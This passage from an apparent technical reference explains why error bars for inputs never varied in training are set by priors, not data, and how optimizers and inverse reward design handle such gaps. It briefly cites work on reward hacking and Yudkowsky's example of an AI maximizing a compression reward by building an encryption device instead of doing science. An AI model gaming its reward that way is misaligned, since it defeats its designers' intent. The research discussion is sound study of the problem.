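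The warning doesn't estimate how wrong the prediction might be. The same flag appears at 180 °C whether the extra heat adds nothing to durability or 15 points. Turning the flag into a probability doesn't change this. If a conformal novelty detector ranks a new coating's distance from 150 °C against the distances of the 200 old ones, a coating at 151 °C ranks above them all and gets a p-value of 1/201, or 0.5 percent, and so does one at 250 °C. The p-value limits how often the detector falsely flags coatings from the old oven, but it carries no information about how heat affects durability.

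A novelty detector's flag also doesn't show whether the unfamiliar input matters. If the laboratory made all 200 coatings in 2025 and recorded the year, every coating made in 2026 is new in that column too. Deciding which warning to act on requires knowing that heat affects coatings and the year mostly doesn't.

Every detector also needs a tolerance. D'Angelo and Henning point out that there is no universal mathematical definition of an out-of-distribution input, so each detection method uses its own. For example, the Ibis machine-learning tools include a step for removing constant columns, which by default removes any column with a variance below 0.0001. Suppose the oven temperature varies with a standard deviation of half a degree. The step would keep the column if the temperature were recorded in degrees, where the variance is 0.25, but remove it if the temperature were recorded in hundreds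 of degrees, where the variance is 0.000025. It would also remove a column of coating thicknesses between 10 and 90 micrometres if the laboratory had recorded them in metres.

The right tolerance for a departure from the training data depends on how much that departure changes the result, which the data don't show. A laboratory that can accept an error of half a point could allow a departure of 50 °C if it expects ten degrees to change the result by about 0.1 points, but only half a degree if it expects a change of 10 points.

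A detector also fails if an earlier step has discarded the input it needs. Feature collapse does this inside a network, and ordinary data preparation often does it before training. The documentation of AutoGluon, a library that automates model fitting, gives the example of a column recording each text's language, which the software drops by default if all the training texts are in one language. A detector that runs after this step cannot use the column to notice a text in another language. The weighted conformal method has the same weakness. Without a temperature column, old and new coatings look alike, so the estimated ratio is close to 1 and the laboratory gets an ordinary finite interval at 180 °C.

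Checking one column at a time misses new combinations of values. In the hardener example, both ingredients varied, but the recipes always used half as much hardener as additive. A recipe with 10 percent additive and 8 percent hardener may be within the recorded range of each ingredient and still be unlike anything in the data. Detecting such a recipe requires checking linear combinations of the columns, again with a tolerance.

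An unrecorded factor can make all of these checks fail. In one test by Lawal and colleagues, the training engines had one type of fault and the test engines included a second. The fault type was not an input, and the two groups' sensor readings overlapped widely. In such a case, the weighted conformal method gives finite intervals instead of abstaining, although its guarantee no longer holds.

### Knowledge from outside the dataset

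Unlike the tests and detectors, outside knowledge can reduce the uncertainty, and in the extreme case remove it. D'Angelo and Henning describe a model class with only two candidate functions, which differ at every input. Data from a limited range are enough to show which one is true, and this removes the uncertainty outside that range too. In terms of the earlier proof, p(c | a) puts all its probability on a single value, because the analyst ruled out every other function before seeing any data.

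Physical laws work in the same way. Suppose a known law of the curing reaction says that ten extra degrees have the same effect as doubling the curing time, so going from 150 °C to 180 °C is equivalent to three doublings. If the laboratory varied the curing time and found that each doubling adds 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, it can predict a gain of 3.6 points at 180 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With τ = 1 and no such law, the standard deviation was 3. Experiments on other resins may have established the law beyond reasonable doubt, but the 200 coatings cured at 150 °C provide no evidence for it. They would look the same if this resin began to char at 170 °C.

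A weaker kind of knowledge is the general experience that trends continue. *JUCAL* gives the example of an electronic component tested between 10 and 120 °C, where every component tested above 100 °C failed. One can still be fairly certain that a component will fail at 500 °C, far outside the data. More generally, *JUCAL* advises that uncertainty should be lower far along a direction with a clear trend than equally far at right angles to it. For the coatings, the error bar should therefore be narrower for extra additive than for a hotter oven.

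This advice is sensible when nothing else is known, and *JUCAL* presents it as depending on prior knowledge. Other knowledge can reverse it. If all the tested components had black casings, a white casing is a step at right angles to the trend, but few engineers would be less sure about a white component at 110 °C than about a black one at 500 °C. An ensemble's uncertainty may not match the advice either. After long training with weight decay, its members may still predict slightly different effects for the additive while all predicting that temperature has no effect. Multiplying the differences between their predictions by a calibration constant then widens the error bar along the trend but leaves temperature's contribution to it at zero.

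### Borrowing the spread of other inputs

Statisticians have a more systematic way to transfer evidence. Suppose the laboratory varied ten other inputs, and that the data determine their ten slopes almost exactly. It assumes that these slopes and the temperature slope c all come from one normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown standard deviation τ. The natural estimate of τ is the square root of the average squared slope:

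τ̂ = √((b₁² + … + b₁₀²)/10)

For k slopes, the relative standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(2k), or 22 percent for ten slopes. If τ̂ is 2 points per unit, the error bar at 180 °C is about 6 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Allowing for uncertainty about τ with a standard vague prior widens the 95 percent interval for c only from ±3.9 to ±4.5.

The error bar on temperature now depends on the data. The two laboratories that started with τ values of 0.1 and 10 would have to give them up if they accepted the shared distribution. But further coatings at 150 °C would not reduce the 22 percent figure, because the ten slopes are already known. Only additional varied inputs would reduce it, and with 100 of them it falls to 7 percent.

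All of this depends on temperature behaving like the other ten inputs. The laboratory can test part of this assumption by predicting the typical size of each of the ten slopes from the other nine. Success would show only that the ten resemble one another. There is some reason to doubt that temperature resembles them, since the laboratory chose to vary those ten and hold temperature fixed.

The choice of units is part of the assumption too. Analysts usually put inputs on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation. The standard deviation of the oven temperature is zero, so the analyst has to choose how many degrees count as one unit. The error bar at 180 °C is 6 points if one unit is 10 degrees, and 2 points if it is 30.

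A cautious chemist might allow a 10 percent chance that temperature belongs to a different class of inputs, with a spread of 20 instead of 2. The variance of c is then

0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 20² = 43.6

which gives a standard deviation of 6.6 instead of 2. One doubt held with 10 percent probability has more than tripled the error bar. That probability stays at 10 percent after any number of coatings at 150 °C, because those coatings are equally probable whichever class temperature belongs to.

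A Gaussian process with one lengthscale for all inputs makes a similar transfer. It learns the lengthscale from the inputs that varied and applies it to temperature, on the assumption that durability changes as quickly per unit of temperature as per unit of any other input. As with feature distances, the error bar then depends on how many degrees count as one unit.

Measurements of related products are usually better evidence, because temperature itself may have varied in them. A laboratory that has measured the effect of temperature on ten other coatings can estimate the spread of that effect among products, again to within about 22 percent. It then has to assume that the new coating resembles the old ones, but not that temperature resembles the additive.

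Young's test on pairs of kernels can show whether a prior contains a link of this kind. The analyst simulates small and large datasets from the prior and checks whether the average epistemic uncertainty at the untried input falls by more than a set threshold between the small datasets and the large ones. If it does, ordinary data carry information about that input under this prior. With 8,000 simulated datasets of each size and two candidate models, the threshold is 0.021, on a scale where the uncertainty of a fair coin is 0.69. The test requires a known prior, and a flat result doesn't rule out a link, because a slow decline can look flat. Finding a link shows the laboratory which assumption it has to defend, but not whether that assumption is true.

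### Pretrained models

Pretrained models take the idea of a shared prior furthest. The best known for tabular data is TabPFN, a neural network that takes in a whole dataset and predicts outcomes for new rows without further fitting. Its developers trained it on about 130 million synthetic datasets (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *TabPFN*). It learned to predict the outcomes in one part of each dataset when given the other part. This training pushes its predictions toward the Bayesian answer under the prior that generated the synthetic data.

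The proof about p(c | a) therefore applies to an ideal version of TabPFN. That model's error bar at 180 °C would depend on how strongly inputs tended to affect outcomes in the synthetic datasets, and on how similar the effects of different inputs were within one dataset. This may be a better starting point than a number a programmer chose, but the synthetic datasets contain no measurements of coatings.

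The real network is further from the ideal here than elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues describe training in which both parts of each synthetic dataset came from the same distribution, so very few columns would have been constant in the first part and then taken a new value in the second.

A feature that was constant in the training data often never reaches TabPFN's network. Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, lists the removal of constant features among the steps that can precede each prediction, depending on the configuration, and its *preprocessing* reference confirms that this step looks for features that are constant in the training data. With the step switched on, TabPFN gives the same prediction and the same error bar at 180 °C as at 150 °C, however good its prior is. Features that did vary can have a milder version of this problem, because some optional rescaling methods move any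 value outside the training range to the edge of that range. Prior Labs also offers a version that keeps some of the distance.

Published tests give more evidence about how TabPFN handles inputs that vary. In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes. They scored each interval by adding its width to a penalty for missing the true value, so lower scores are better. With ten inputs, 400 training points and little noise, the Gaussian process scored 0.03 on one standard test function and TabPFN scored 0.47. On another, the Gaussian process scored 1.59 and TabPFN scored 0.50. They attribute much of the Gaussian process's advantage, where it has one, to a kernel that suits the function. If the choice of prior matters this much for inputs that varied, there is little reason to trust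 either model's default for one that didn't. An easy and direct test would be to hold one input constant in the rows the model reads, vary it in the rows the model predicts, and repeat this for functions in which that input has a weak or a strong effect.

These replies narrow the claim that the data have no influence on the error bar. When an input never changed, the data can show that it was constant, and they can influence the error bar for changing it if an assumption links it to inputs that did vary. But they cannot test that assumption, which is why the two chemists with opposite views of heat could not settle their dispute with data from 150 °C.

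## How an optimizer exploits error bars that the data did not set

No test on the 200 coatings can show whether the error bar at 180 °C is right, but an optimizer that uses error bars will act on it anyway. Cautious optimizers usually maximize a *lower confidence bound*, which is the predicted score minus a multiple of its epistemic standard deviation:

L(u, z) = μ(u, z) − κσ(u, z)

The multiplier κ sets how cautious the bound is. If the error is normally distributed and the error bar is correct, a recipe's true average durability lies above the bound about 98 percent of the time when κ = 2.

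Kim and colleagues point out that optimizers that can order new measurements instead seek out uncertain designs to learn from them. If such an optimizer starts with a wrong error bar at 180 °C, a few test coatings correct it. An offline optimizer makes its final choice with the error bar it started with.

### A temperature penalty that is too small, too large or zero

Suppose the surrogate predicts that ten extra degrees change durability by s points, with a standard deviation of d. Ignoring the small remaining uncertainty about the additive, moving the oven by z changes the bound by

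sz − κd|z|

If |s| is larger than κd, the bound keeps rising in the direction of the predicted gain, and the optimizer goes to the end of the oven's range. If |s| is smaller, the optimizer stays at 150 °C. The 200 coatings can affect which of these happens only through links the analyst assumed.

The two chemists with opposite views of heat saw the same coatings, but one then expected a gain of 1.6 points per ten degrees and the other a loss of 1.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. With κ = 2, the first chemist's bound rises by 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 points for every ten degrees of heating, and the second's rises by 0.4 for every ten degrees of cooling. Two cautious optimizers with the same data therefore set the oven to opposite ends of its range. With κ = 3, both leave it at 150 °C. The laboratory could tune κ on withheld coatings, but that would show only how cautious to be when changing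 the additive.

The penalty can also vanish while the predicted gain remains. After long training with weight decay on an uncentered temperature column, every member of an ensemble predicted a gain of 0.133 points per degree. Because the members agree, the penalty is zero for every value of κ. The bound is therefore 4 points higher at 180 °C than at 150 °C, and 13 points higher at 250 °C, if the oven reaches that temperature. If the resin chars at 170 °C, the optimizer ruins the coating even though it follows its safety rule.

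An error bar that is too wide causes a loss that is harder to notice. Suppose a chemist has good reason to expect one extra point per ten degrees, but the laboratory enters a standard deviation of 10 for that slope. With κ = 2 the bound falls by 19 points per ten degrees, so the optimizer will never raise the oven temperature. If the chemist is right, the laboratory misses out on 3 points at 180 °C and never finds out, because it never makes that coating. An error bar that is too wide may still be better than one that is too narrow if a bad coating could injure someone.

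In the remaining case, the surrogate predicts no effect of temperature and reports no uncertainty about it. This happens in a neural network ensemble after long weight decay on a centered column. It always happens with decision trees, because a tree can only split on a column whose values differ between training rows. The bound is then flat in z, and gradient ascent stays at 150 °C only because the gradient in that direction is zero. If the laboratory subtracts a penalty for energy use of 0.01 points per ten degrees, the optimizer lowers the oven temperature to 20 °C to save 0.13 points, and the surrogate predicts the same durability even though the coating would not cure. In a random mutation search, the temperature drifts even without this penalty, because the search keeps any candidate with a better additive fraction, whatever its temperature.

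### When there are many unvaried directions

A penalty that works when the data has one unvaried direction can fail when there are many, and real datasets can have dozens. The following calculation is this reference's own, and starts from Young's result that each member of a linear ensemble keeps its random starting slopes in directions the data never varied.

Take M members, m unvaried directions and no weight decay. Each member has a starting slope in each direction, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation α. Averaging over the members leaves a slope of typical size α/√M in each direction. Together these form a vector of length about

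α√m/√M = α√(m/M)

The ensemble's prediction rises at this rate if the optimizer moves in the direction of that vector. The members' disagreement about the slope in that direction is still about α, because for normal draws the spread around an average is independent of the average itself. Per unit of distance, the bound therefore changes by about

α(√(m/M) − κ)

This is positive when m exceeds κ²M. The bound then rises without limit, and the optimizer stops only at the edge of the search range. The starting scale α multiplies both terms, so it affects how fast the bound rises but not whether it rises. Weight decay at a common rate shrinks every member's slopes by the same factor, so it also leaves the condition unchanged until the slopes are nearly zero.

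For five members and κ = 2, the threshold is 20 directions. With 40 directions, the prediction rises by 2.83α per unit of distance and the penalty subtracts 2α, so the bound rises by 0.83α. The starting slopes are random, so the outcome varies between ensembles. The probability that the bound rises along the average slope can be calculated from the F distribution, a standard distribution for ratios of variances.

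| Unvaried directions (m) | Rise in prediction | Net change in the bound | Chance that the bound rises | Rise where all members agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45α | −1.55α | 1% | none |
| 10 | 1.41α | −0.59α | 26% | 1.10α |
| 20 | 2.00α | 0 | 57% | 1.79α |
| 40 | 2.83α | +0.83α | 89% | 2.68α |

The last column shows a worse problem. Instead of following the average slope, the optimizer can look for a direction in which all M members predict exactly the same gain. This means solving M linear equations in m unknowns, and a solution almost always exists once m is at least M. Along that direction the disagreement is zero, and the bound rises at about α√((m − M + 1)/M) for any κ. Gradient ascent on the bound finds such directions without being designed to, because the penalty does not increase along them. Five unvaried directions are therefore enough to make the penalty ineffective with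 five members, and raising κ from 2 to 100 does not help. Replacing the bound with the lowest prediction of any member does not help either, because all the predictions rise together.

When the ensemble size and the number of directions m are both large, the ensemble needs more than about m(1 + 1/κ²) members before every direction carries a net penalty. For 40 directions and κ = 2, that is 50 members, but many published ensembles have five or ten. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that, in ensembles that score language model outputs, the risk from an error all members share cannot be estimated without information from outside the ensemble.

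In the same linear model, exact Bayesian inference with independent N(0, τ²) priors keeps the mean slope at zero in every unvaried direction, so the bound falls by κτ per unit of distance, however many such directions there are. The choice of τ changes how steeply the bound falls, but any positive value keeps the optimizer at 150 °C. The drawback is that it stays there even if heat would help. This protection also requires exact inference. If an analyst approximates the posterior with five sampled models, each unvaried direction gets five random slopes, and the optimizer can again exploit their nonzero average, with τ in place of α. Small ensembles of Osband and colleagues' randomized prior functions have the same weakness, because the fixed random functions do not average to zero.

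The calculation assumes a linear surrogate, so its numbers do not apply to a ReLU network, whose slopes change from place to place. But a ReLU network becomes linear far enough along any straight line, and there the same comparison between average slope and disagreement determines whether the bound keeps rising.

Choosing the best of a long list has a similar effect. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that if prediction errors average zero and have spread σ, picking the top-scoring of N candidates can inflate its score by up to 2σ√(ln N) on average. They also give cases in which the inflation grows at that rate. For 1,000 candidates, the limit is about 5.3σ. Subtracting the same 2σ from every candidate's score would not change the ranking, so the same candidate would be chosen. A penalty protects against this only if it is larger where the errors are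 larger, and the data cannot be used to set such a penalty in a direction that never varied.

### What experiments on uncertainty penalties found

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show modest benefits from penalizing uncertainty. Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five tasks from Design-Bench, a standard collection of offline design problems. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on its best one. Gradient ascent had an average rank of 12.0 with a single surrogate, 11.8 with the average prediction of an ensemble, and 11.6 with the ensemble's lowest prediction, a simple form of pessimism. The choice of task affected scores far more than pessimism did. On Ant, in which the optimizer sets 60 numbers describing a robot's body, the pessimistic version scored 0.28 and the single surrogate 0.27, while the best robot already in the dataset scored 0.57. On a DNA-binding task, all three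 versions scored at least 0.97, against 0.44 for the best sequence in the data.

The top-ranked method, by Qian and colleagues, uses disagreement differently. It builds paths of improving designs, all taken from the dataset, and trains a generative model on those paths. High disagreement only makes a path follow the surrogate's gradient less closely. On the coating data, every path would stay at 150 °C whatever the members' starting weights were.

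*Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (Rimon, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the error bar itself. The tasks are to design RNA sequences that attract many ribosomes (5′UTR), DNA sequences that bind a yeast protein (TFBind-10), and variants of green fluorescent protein (GFP). The methods keep an archive of varied designs and replace an entry when a similar design scores higher. One baseline, MAP-Elites, scores designs by the average prediction of ten networks, and another, One-Shot QD, subtracts a multiple of the networks' disagreement from that average, as in the lower confidence bound. The paper's own method, POME, adds a foundation model trained on large collections of natural sequences, which rates how plausible a sequence is. The table gives the normalized true score of the best design, averaged over five or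 ten runs.

| Method | 5′UTR | TFBind-10 | GFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites, no penalty | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| One-Shot QD, penalty on disagreement | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Foundation model's rating only | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| POME, same uncertainty for every design | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| POME, ensemble | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| POME, Gaussian process | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The penalty made almost no difference on two tasks. On GFP it raised the best score by 0.15, with large variation between runs, while the average score of the proposed batch fell from 0.43 to 0.40. One-Shot QD also trains its networks to predict conservatively, so even that gain may not come from the penalty. On 5′UTR and GFP, the true scores of both baselines increased and then fell during the search, while their predicted scores kept rising.

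The foundation model's rating, which ignores the task's measurements, beat the penalized baseline on all three tasks. Outside knowledge therefore seems to have helped more than the error bars, although this variant also appears to have used the foundation model to propose mutations. The error bars did carry some information, because giving every design the same uncertainty lowered POME's best GFP score from 0.96 to 0.79.

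Replacing the ensemble with a Gaussian process barely changed the best scores. The average score of the batch rose from 0.48 to 0.67 on GFP and fell from 0.61 to 0.56 on TFBind-10. Rimon and colleagues conclude, fairly for these tasks, that POME does not depend heavily on the choice of estimator. But in a direction the training data never varied, the two estimators get their error bars from entirely different settings, so the similar results could mean that such directions hardly mattered here, or that the foundation model kept the search away from them. A hard limit also helped on GFP, because the archive methods could not move more than ten mutations from the natural protein. Plain gradient ascent had no such limit, and its best design scored 0.27.

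POME also scores a design by the probability that it exceeds a threshold, rather than by a lower confidence bound. The threshold is set three quarters of the way up the range of scores in the data. If a design is predicted to fall short of the threshold, more uncertainty raises that probability. For a shortfall of one point, the probability is 2 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 31 percent with a standard deviation of 2. An inflated error bar on temperature could therefore push this search toward hotter ovens, whereas it would hold back a search that maximizes a lower bound.

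Conservative surrogates gave uneven results in Ma and Zhao's experiments, which used three design problems with every true score known. One type of surrogate predicted the 20th percentile of the outcome instead of its average. On the classifier-tuning problem, two surrogates trained this way overpredicted random designs by more than the tolerance at similar rates, 9 and 12 percent. When each picked the best of 100 candidates, one was reliable, but the other's picks fell short of their predicted value 30 percent of the time. Ma and Zhao also tested a conformal lower limit, designed so that the true score would fall below it at most 20 percent of the time. The limit met that target on random candidates, but for some surrogates it failed on up to 99 percent of the candidates they selected.

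Penalties that are too strong also measurably reduce performance. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) studied agents that learn to act from fixed recordings. On average across benchmarks, penalty coefficients of 1 and 5 generally hurt performance, and a coefficient of 0.04 did about as well as no penalty. Some individual tasks benefited from a penalty.

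Other methods use a different safeguard instead of an error bar. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) and *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) present ways to train surrogates whose average prediction changes little when their weights are perturbed. The later method improved existing optimizers by up to 9.6 percent. But both methods average over the training inputs, where z = 0, so neither restrains the first-layer weights on temperature.

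In *Diversity By Design*, Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025) penalize the distance between the distribution of proposed designs and that of the dataset. The penalty doesn't depend on the surrogate's starting weights, so it can act on temperature even when all the ensemble members agree. One version of the method ranked 23rd on average among the 25 methods Qian and colleagues compared. However, that comparison counted only the best design, while Yao and colleagues aim for a varied set.

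### A test that isolates the problem

None of these design experiments tests unvaried directions separately, though their datasets may well contain some. GFP has 237 positions with 19 possible substitutions at each, and any substitution that never occurs in the data is a constant column. The published scores combine moves along such columns with moves along inputs that varied, so either could cause a bad result.

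TFBind-10 would suit a direct test, because laboratory measurements cover all 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten DNA letters. An experimenter could keep only the 262,144 sequences with the letter A in fifth place, train on the lower-scoring half of them, and let the optimizer change all ten letters. The true effect of replacing the A is known from the measurements. Repeating this for each position and letter gives 40 datasets, and the fixed letter should matter a lot in some and very little in others. A control dataset of the same size, in which the fifth letter varies, would show how much the missing variation contributes to any failure. 5′UTR and GFP are less suitable, because the "true" score there comes from another neural network, which has the same problem wherever its training data never varied.

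For each dataset, the experimenter would record how often the optimizer replaces the fixed letter, the bound's value for the new sequence, and that sequence's actual score. Changing the scale of the starting weights, the weight decay or a Gaussian process's lengthscale for the fixed letter should change the bound's value but have little effect on accuracy on withheld sequences. If the error bars for replacing the fixed letter still tracked the true effect across the 40 datasets, the surrogate would have to be using relevant information from the other nine positions.

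Testing the κ²M threshold requires a separate simulation with continuous inputs, because a DNA letter can be swapped but not increased without limit. The experimenter would fit linear ensembles to data with 1, 10, 20 and 40 constant columns and run gradient ascent on the bound. If the calculation is right, five-member ensembles should fail with five or more constant columns, whatever the value of κ. Multiplying all starting weights by ten should make the optimizer leave the data faster but no more often.

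## Guarding against harms that nobody foresaw

In the examples so far, the laboratory knew that it wanted durable coatings and was unsure only how to make them. The goal can also be wrong. A coating cured at 250 °C might last for decades and give off a toxic vapour, and an optimizer told to maximize durability would choose it. One proposed safeguard is to give the optimizer a probability distribution over possible goals, so that it can avoid plans that would be terrible under some of them. But if nobody considered what they would want from a coating cured at 250 °C, the distribution over goals there depends on the prior, just as the surrogate's error bar did.

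### How designers come to approve a bad goal

Yudkowsky gives a real example of an unforeseen maximum, a high-scoring but bad plan that the designer never considered. In 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for getting better at compressing its sensory data, and expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could instead build a device that encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, then compress to almost nothing.

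The plans the designer thinks of serve as training data. Suppose a plan's score is a weighted sum of its features, and one feature has the same value in every plan the designer considers. Changing that feature's weight adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change their order. The designer's approval of the order therefore fits every possible weight equally well.

Yudkowsky notes that tests during development can mislead in the same way if the AI has few options then and gains more later. Learning the goal from data instead of writing it by hand doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a complicated learned function can also have its maximum at a point nobody checked.

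### Treating the stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for a robot to allow for such gaps. In its example, a designer named Alice writes a reward function, which scores each path the robot could take. She has grass and dirt in mind and never thinks of lava. The proposed robot treats her function as evidence about what she wants, interpreted in light of the environment she had in mind, whereas an ordinary robot would apply it literally everywhere.

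Let φ(ξ) list the features of a path ξ, such as how many grass cells it crosses. Let w be the weights Alice really intends, so that the path is worth wᵀφ(ξ) to her. What she writes down is a different set of weights, w̃. The model assumes that she is more likely to write w̃ if it makes the robot behave well, judged by w, in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average feature list of a robot that follows w̃ in training, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over all the weights she could have written.

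The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes. The intended weight on lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so P(w̃ | w) does not depend on it. By the same proof as for the oven temperature, the distribution of that weight given the other weights stays the same as in the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to a feature throughout training changes nothing, because the constant cancels. Alice's choice would therefore have been just as uninformative about lava if every possible path had crossed exactly three lava cells.

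This uncertainty does not change the robot's behavior by itself, because maximizing the average reward over many possible weights gives the same choices as using the average weights. If the prior for lava has a mean of zero, such a robot treats lava as harmless, however wide the prior is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their robot plan for the worst case. It draws a set of possible weights from the posterior and looks for a path that scores well even under the least favorable ones.

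Suppose the direct route crosses one lava cell, and a detour loses 1 point. If the prior for the lava weight is N(0, τ²) and the robot draws 100 samples, the lowest will typically be about −2.5τ. With τ = 1, the worst case is a loss of about 2.5 points, so the robot takes the detour. With τ = 0.1, the worst case is a loss of about 0.25 points, so it crosses the lava. The protection comes from combining a deliberately wide prior with risk aversion, and Alice's reward function provides neither.

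### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, with a target for the robot to reach. The test map was 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. A robot using the new method avoided lava far more reliably than one that optimized the reward literally. In a second version, two sensors gave matching readings in every training cell, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. As in the hardener example, training could not show which sensor the reward should depend on. With worst-case planning, the robot went to a target that both sensors read as the target.

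The simple versions gave the robot a lava indicator, which a designer who never thought of lava would be unlikely to include, so the harder versions removed it. Each cell instead produced 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. In one version, Alice fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. Lava produced unfamiliar combinations of the 50 numbers. Reward functions that punish those combinations explain her choice as well as the one she wrote does, and the robot avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions. This result is the paper's best evidence that a wide prior can account for a harm that nobody named.

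In the other hard version, Alice trained a classifier to recognize the three known terrains and defined the reward on its output. All the methods did worse. The classifier could represent lava only in terms of dirt, grass and target, and there was a good chance that at least one lava cell on a map would look like a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their own method struggled because the classifier's nonlinear output makes the inference harder. But better inference can't help if the classifier gives a lava cell exactly the same output as a target. Every reward function defined on that output then values the two cells equally, so widening the prior makes no difference.

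The results also benefited somewhat from hindsight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planning method by comparing several on the two simple versions, with lava already on the test map. A designer who had not foreseen lava could not have made that comparison.

### What worst-case planning gives up

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain because it might be lava also avoids a giant pot of gold if it has never seen one. The laboratory that didn't try a hotter oven because its error bar was too wide had a similar loss.

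Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because only differences between rewards matter. Suppose a robot must step on one of two unfamiliar terrains, A or B, with independent N(0, 1) priors on their weights. If the programmer measures all rewards relative to B, B scores zero under every sample of the weights, while A scores below zero under some of them, so the robot chooses B. Measuring relative to A would make the robot choose A instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average features of the training environment worked best. They suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the right reference point to vary with the situation.

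In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer a natural baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, although they use it to define harm and not to plan. They also argue that the existing state of the world carries information about preferences, partly because people have spent a long time arranging it to suit themselves and partly because their desires evolved to fit it, as the need for oxygen did. If so, when a feature has never varied, that is a reason to expect that changing it would be bad. The EmpCov prior treats a constant input as irrelevant instead. Data in which the feature is constant cannot show which treatment is right.

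The reward functions the robot considers also limit the method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that it cannot work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if Lavaland described each terrain by its red, green and blue color values, probably no linear function of those values would capture what Alice wants.

The number of features matters too. With 100 samples and at least 100 features that never varied in training, some combination of changes almost always scores as an improvement under every sample, by the same argument as for ensembles. A robot on a small grid may never be able to make that combination of changes, but an optimizer with many more options might.

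### What later work has added

Later methods mostly narrow the distribution by asking people questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a person repeatedly picks the best of several candidate reward functions for one training environment. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) found that this method came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward, because a single environment often doesn't reveal all of the reward's features.

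Liampas's version moves through batches of environments and adds a cautious planner. One experiment comes close to testing unvaried directions, because some features stayed at zero in the early batches and could vary only in later ones. The system reached its best performance after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when all features were available from the start. But each of the six batches had ten updates, so 40 updates were complete before the last features had varied. A likely explanation is that the system chose from a fixed list of candidate reward functions. Evidence about the early features could then rule out all but one candidate, which would also fix the weights on the remaining features. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about adapting to unknown features than it seems, because the true reward was already on the list. The simulated person who answered the questions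 also knew that reward.

Liampas also reports a drawback called *blindness to success*. A planner that prefers certainty too strongly can ignore its goal and stay where it detects no risk, or can even do something harmful if the reward for it is certain enough.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, make the wide prior explicit. Their robot arm learns from demonstrations of tasks such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. For features the robot learned poorly from the demonstrations, they replace what it inferred with a flat prior, so that all the information about those features comes from later questions. In simulation, the average score after five questions was 13 percent higher than with a standard method. A study with 12 people also found a clear benefit.

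Their method takes a list of candidate features as given and uses variation to decide which ones people taught poorly. The detection rule comes from their earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). It treats high variation in a feature between demonstrations as a sign that the teacher paid little attention to it, and low variation as a sign that the teacher controlled it carefully. A feature that never varied would therefore count as well taught. If a cup always stayed far from the laptop, the teacher may have been careful, or there may have been no laptop within reach, and the variance is zero in both cases.

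*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses uncertainty as a stand-in for mistakes in the reward, and gives less weight to rewards when both models and people are uncertain about them. In a direction the training data never varied, the models may agree without evidence, as ensembles do after long weight decay. People can add information there, but only about possibilities they think of.

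### Whether full uncertainty defeats Goodhart effects

Planning for the worst case ignores how probable each goal is. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, argued instead for averaging over goals, provided that the distribution includes all of the designers' uncertainty. The "closest unblocked strategy" problem is that when designers forbid one bad plan, an optimizer tends to switch to the most similar plan they did not forbid. In Armstrong's example, a robot penalized for running over babies smashes vases instead. Armstrong proposed that the robot treat the baby as one example of what people value. From other labelled objects, it might estimate that people care about one type of object in six, and then take a longer route around objects it has no information about. It could also detect that people keep raising their estimates and correct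 for that in advance.

This is the same method as estimating the effect of temperature from ten other slopes, and it depends on the same assumption that the unfamiliar object resembles the familiar ones. Armstrong concluded that no Goodhart problem would remain if designers properly accounted for all their uncertainty, but admitted that some human uncertainty might not fit into the AI's model.

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, replied that an average of many somewhat wrong goals is itself somewhat wrong, and asked why it should withstand hard optimization when its components do not. The probability assigned to the true goal only sets the rate at which the optimizer trades it off against the others. Unless that probability is above one half, the optimizer may sacrifice the true goal entirely for large enough gains on the others.

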